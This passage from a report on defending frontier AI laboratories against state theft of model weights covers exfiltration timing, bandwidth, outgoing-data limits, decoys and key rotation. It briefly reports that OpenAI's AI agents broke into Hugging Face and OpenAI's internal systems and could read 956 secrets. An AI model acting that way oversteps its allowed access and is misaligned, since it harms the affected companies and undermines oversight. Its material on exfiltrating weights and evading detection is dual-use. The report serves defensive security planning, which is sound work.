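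If the flaw is in the laboratory's own systems, no other victim can detect an attack and warn the laboratory. But the laboratory can fix the flaw as soon as it understands the problem, and can choose when to take any step the intruder would notice. Barracuda was in a similar position, and its first clean-up scripts alerted the attackers.

### Have states broken into AI developers?

There is no known public report of a state stealing weights from a frontier laboratory in 2025 or 2026. There is good evidence that Chinese organisations want what the laboratories have, but the known attempts to get it used other methods.

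*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that a China-aligned group impersonated an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to steal logins from AI policy experts. This was spying on people around the laboratories rather than a break-in at one.

Another method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports a warning from US agencies that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had sent millions of requests to US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese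 AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Distillation uses the same service paying customers use, so it needs no exploit. If it works well enough, a state has less reason to spend a valuable exploit on stealing the weights. But Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that models made this way usually perform much worse than the originals. A state that wants the best model therefore still has a reason to steal its weights.

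Two incidents at OpenAI show what intruders can find in a laboratory's internal systems, though neither is known to have involved a state. Hackers reportedly got into the company's internal messaging and took details of its AI designs, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). In 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into OpenAI's internal systems. There they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

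The lack of a known theft by a state is only weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 breach but kept it from the public.

### When would a state use its exploit on a laboratory?

In the timing model, an approaching patch mainly leads a state to attack targets that were not worth the risk before. A frontier laboratory would probably have been worth the risk from the beginning. The Ivanti attackers, for example, broke into MITRE ten days before disclosure. When a laboratory hears about a flaw, a state may already have used it against the laboratory weeks before. A victim's discovery of an attack could also prompt a state to use the same exploit on a laboratory before the patch arrives.

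A laboratory with unusually good monitoring might be an exception. Suppose the exploit in the model's worked example has only a 5 per cent chance of surviving an attack on such a laboratory, instead of the usual 50 per cent. The stakes must then be at least about 6.9 to justify an attack, but they can't exceed 6, so the state should leave the laboratory alone. When a patch is coming, the minimum falls below 1, and the laboratory becomes worth attacking. Good monitoring could therefore delay an attack until the last days before a patch.

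No state in these episodes is known to have left its most valuable target until last. When a warning arrives, a laboratory should prepare for a new attack, but it has at least as much reason to check whether it has already been attacked.

A surge could also hide an attack on a laboratory among thousands of others, whether or not the attackers intended this. MITRE's gateway had one web shell from the targeted break-in and another that matched the mass attack. An investigator who found only the second could have treated MITRE as one victim among 1,700, reset the gateway and missed the intruders deeper in the network. A laboratory caught in a mass attack should still investigate its own case fully.

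There is better evidence that intruders who are already inside a network hurry when defenders find them, because the Barracuda attackers did so twice. They were trying to keep their access, however, and investigators have not reported that they copied data any faster. An intruder in an AI laboratory might put copying the model weights quickly ahead of installing another backdoor, because an intruder with a complete copy would have less need to stay.

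### Does it help to make a state burn an exploit?

Defenders usually gain something when a state exposes an exploit by using it. An AI laboratory gains only if the state used the exploit on someone else, because the laboratory cannot take back a copy of its weights the way it can replace a stolen password.

The cost of an exploit is also unlikely to deter an attack on a laboratory. RAND reported market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, compared with training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Training GPT-4 thus cost about 30 times as much as the most expensive exploit. Exploit prices and training costs have since changed. An exploit may also be worth more to a state than its market price because it can serve several operations, but a state that wanted a model's weights would probably accept losing one.

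Defences that require the attacker to use several exploits are more promising. RAND's independent layers are meant to do this, since each must stay secure even if all the others fail. For illustration, if an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer, an attack would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent of the time and eight about 0.4 per cent of the time.

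These percentages hold only if the layers are independent. If one stolen administrator password works on three of the four layers, those three count as one, and the attacker faces only two independent layers. RAND also warns that a state may have 50 zero-days available instead of two, which is why it recommends more layers at the higher levels.

### How long would it take to copy the weights?

RAND wrote in 2024 that some frontier models were already one terabyte or larger. Copying one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and a little over nine days at 10. The table gives the steady speed an intruder would need to copy one terabyte within various periods from the episodes.

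| Period | Length | Speed needed for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| NetScaler 2026, from the first rumours on Reddit to the patch | 2 days | 46 megabits per second |
| Exchange, from the worldwide scan to the patch | 4 days | 23 megabits per second |
| Chrome, from the first known attack to the patch | 6 days | 15 megabits per second |
| Ivanti, from disclosure to the first patches | 21 days | 4.4 megabits per second |
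| Ivanti, from the first known attack to disclosure | 38 days | 2.4 megabits per second |
| Barracuda, from the first known attack to its discovery | About 220 days | 0.4 megabits per second |

An intruder with access to the weights could therefore have copied them during any of these periods over an ordinary office connection. The quiet phases offer the better opportunity because they allow a slower transfer, which is easier to hide. In the Barracuda case, the transfer would have needed less bandwidth than a typical video call. Patching quickly is not enough to prevent this kind of theft, since most of the copying could be finished before defenders knew of the flaw.

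An intruder who hacks a gateway still has to find the model weights, obtain the necessary permissions and find a way to send them out. The intruders at MITRE needed about five days to get from the gateway to an administrator account that controlled the virtual machines. An intruder who moved at that pace and then copied one terabyte at 10 megabits per second would need about two weeks. That is less than the three weeks that Ivanti's customers waited for a patch, but more than the four days before the Exchange patch. A well-defended laboratory should take longer to get through than MITRE's research network, though a well-prepared intruder could be faster.

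The size of the model is also uncertain. Newer models may be larger, which would slow the theft, but a thief may not need a full-quality copy. RAND advises laboratories to assume that the useful part of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the stored files. Under that assumption, copying would take about 22 hours at 10 megabits per second instead of nine days. Brown and colleagues found that compression designed for theft could shorten the transfer from months to days, although they ran their main tests on models far smaller than frontier ones.

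### Disconnecting before there is a patch

For Ivanti's customers in 2024 and NetScaler's in September 2026, disconnecting the device was the only reliable protection until a patch existed.

Even RAND's deadlines for installing patches are too long for a surge. A laboratory at SL3 has seven days to install a critical update on production systems, but the mass attacks on Exchange and, in 2026, on NetScaler were under way within about two days of the patches' release. A laboratory that could not patch its internet-facing devices within hours would have needed to take them offline.

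Because warnings can come on a weekend, as the NetScaler ones did, somebody on duty must have the authority to disconnect a device without first finding a senior executive. RAND's SL2 benchmark includes a qualified team on call at all hours, and its SL4 benchmark gives the security team a veto over network decisions that could weaken security. Neither explicitly authorizes the person on duty to disconnect the company's VPN. CISA's order to disconnect Ivanti gateways applied only to federal civilian agencies, so a private laboratory would have had to make the decision itself.

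The disruption from disconnecting a device depends on what else relies on it. Dutch hospitals that disconnected their NetScaler appliances lost their online patient portals. A laboratory's staff might lose remote access, including the engineers it needs for the investigation. The laboratory can reduce this disruption in advance by keeping its training systems and customer services independent of the office VPN, and by preparing backup remote access through another vendor's product.

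Such warnings should also be fairly rare, because any one company uses only a few of the edge devices in which attackers find zero-days each year. Some will still be false alarms, and employees who lose a working day to one may object the next time.

Disconnecting a gateway also does little about an intruder who has already moved beyond it, as the intruders at MITRE had.

### Searching for intruders before they know

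After installing a patch, a laboratory has to find out whether someone broke in before it was installed. At SL3, RAND recommends regularly comparing important software with a clean master copy. Ivanti's integrity checker worked in a similar way, but intruders who controlled the gateway could falsify its results. The comparison is therefore more trustworthy if a separate machine does it on a copy of the device's storage.

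Logs need the same protection. Under RAND's SL2 benchmark, a laboratory stores records of access to weights in a system that nobody can edit, and at SL4 the hardware prevents changes. A laboratory also has to keep its logs for longer than the common 90 days. Keeping them for two years would cover most intrusions like those that used the BRICKSTORM backdoor, but the laboratory would need more storage and would have more sensitive information to protect.

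RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, so that any attempt to open the copy raises an alarm. Many of the experts it consulted doubted that such decoys work. The NetScaler attacks are a little evidence that they do, since a GreyNoise decoy recorded an attack three days before disclosure. But that decoy was on the open internet, and a careful intruder inside a laboratory might recognise a fake.

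All this requires many skilled people. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of the company's staff if that is more, and its benchmark for SL4 is about 100 people.

The Barracuda case suggests that a laboratory that finds an intruder should first search quietly for every backdoor and stolen account, then remove them all at once. A partial clean-up warns the intruder and leaves some of the access in place. Investigators should also avoid the laboratory's ordinary email and chat, which the intruder may be reading.

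Secrecy is easier to maintain when few people need to know. Volexity apparently investigated quietly for weeks before the Ivanti disclosure without setting off a surge, whereas the NetScaler warnings of 2026 went to many organisations and soon leaked.

The intruder can keep stealing data during the search, and at 10 megabits per second could take 108 gigabytes a day. If the intruder is close to the weights, the laboratory may have to cut off access immediately and accept that it will miss some backdoors. It could also slow the connection and blame a technical fault, though a suspicious intruder might not believe this.

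Waiting can also harm others if the flaw is in a shared product. The laboratory can limit this harm by immediately sending the vendor a private report while keeping its own investigation quiet. But the report may leak, as one probably did in the Exchange case, and some laws or contracts require a company to report an intrusion within a fixed time. The laboratory has more freedom to wait when the flaw is in its own software, because no other customers are at risk.

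### Ending sessions and replacing keys

Patches did not invalidate the session tokens stolen from NetScaler or the machine keys stolen from SharePoint. After a possible intrusion, a laboratory should therefore assume that the attackers copied every secret they could reach. That may be hundreds of secrets; OpenAI's agents could read 956.

Ending sessions is easy, but replacing keys is harder because programs use them to connect to storage, to each other and to outside services. If a laboratory overlooks a program that still uses an old key, that program stops working, perhaps in the middle of a long training run. A laboratory that replaces its keys regularly will know where they are and can replace them faster in an emergency.

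A laboratory can also make stolen sessions less useful in advance. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires staff to confirm their identity with a physical security key for each sensitive action, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. Someone with a stolen token could then read some internal pages but would have trouble getting at the model weights. At SL3, permissions also expire unless somebody renews them.

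These measures work only if the intruder has left the laboratory's systems. An intruder who still has a hidden backdoor can steal the new keys as soon as the laboratory creates them. This is another reason to finish the search before replacing anything, or to replace the keys again afterwards.

### Limiting outgoing data

A laboratory can also limit how much data leaves the systems that hold the weights, which works even against an unknown flaw. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than that, whatever exploit they used.

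RAND proposed different limits for its higher levels. The table applies them to a model of one terabyte.

| Limit | Time to copy all the weights | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| SL3: 1 per cent of the weights a year, for researchers who run their own code on them | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4: 5 per cent a year, for all continuous connections | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month, for everything that leaves an isolated network | 20 months | 2 months |

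All but one of these times are much longer than the quiet phases in the episodes. The exception, two months, is shorter than the Barracuda attackers' seven months of access. The SL5 limit looks loose because it is a fixed amount, so it suits larger models better. It equals 5 per cent a year for a 12-terabyte model. A laboratory at SL5 must also meet the SL4 limit, and several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network.

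RAND's suggested figures for SL3 give each researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte and allow up to 50 accounts. If every account used its full quota, 50 gigabytes could leave each month, which adds up to 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model in a year. An intruder would have to control many accounts to exploit this, but a laboratory that wants to stay below 1 per cent should set a smaller quota.

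Such limits also make it safer to investigate quietly. RAND gives the example of a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. An intruder using that connection could steal less than 10 megabytes a day, compared with 108 gigabytes on an unrestricted connection of 10 megabits per second. Investigators could then spend several weeks on the case without risking much of the model.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate users. A rough calculation explains part of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues assume that a user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A limit of 5 per cent of the model's size a year would allow one installation with a one-terabyte model to send out 137 megabytes a day, enough for only about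 4,600 such users, while a popular service has millions.

If a company spread its users over many installations, an intruder who controlled several of them could still combine what they sent out. *Haiku to Opus* proposes a better solution, which relies on text being easier to compress than weights. The most capable model would give very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full response for the user. The weaker model could then have a looser limit, because losing its weights would be less serious. This remains a proposal, and it would make the service more complicated.

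Research inside the laboratory would suffer too. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and four colleagues, March 2026) develops RAND's highest security level into a draft standard. Under it, hardware limits how fast data can leave the "weight enclaves", isolated systems that may each occupy only one building. Staff would have to carry larger transfers between buildings on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this could make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

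A limit on the volume of outgoing data does not protect secrets that fit in a small file. A ten-megabyte document about a model's design takes eight seconds to send at 10 megabits per second, and an employee can remember its main ideas. A follow-up RAND study found that algorithmic insights, the ideas that make training more efficient, are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and systems. An intruder who had only two to six days, as in some of the episodes, would probably find such documents easier to take than the weights. Limits on outgoing data also do not prevent distillation, which relies on answers the company chooses to send.

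If the weights leak, a hidden watermark may help the laboratory recognise a stolen copy and work out when and where the thief took it. Brown and colleagues found that such a mark took few resources to add and survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. The mark would help establish blame, but it would not stop anyone from using the model.

### Who would build the stronger defences?

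RAND noted in 2024 that developers' voluntary safety policies linked security to the danger of each model but did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. The draft SL5 standard is more specific and forbids connections between the protected network and the outside world, so an attacker could not enter through an internet-facing VPN gateway. Where protected sites have to communicate over long distances, it requires two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product would not be enough to read the traffic.

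Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Attackers in several of the episodes needed only days, so six months is far too long for a response to a warning about a flaw. A laboratory would instead have to switch when it built a sufficiently dangerous model, whether or not anyone had reported an attack. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their help but say that those staff do not necessarily endorse all of it, and the help does not commit either company to following the draft.

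*AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that private companies will not invest enough in security by themselves, because each additional layer of protection costs a company much more while most of the benefit to national security goes to the rest of society. It also concludes that governments would have to provide some of what SL5 requires, such as counterintelligence support against foreign agents.

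This argument is convincing for isolated buildings and staff vetting, which are expensive and partly beyond a company's legal powers. It applies less to the measures that the episodes support most directly, because a laboratory can keep two years of logs, practise replacing its keys and let its night shift disconnect a gateway without a government's help.
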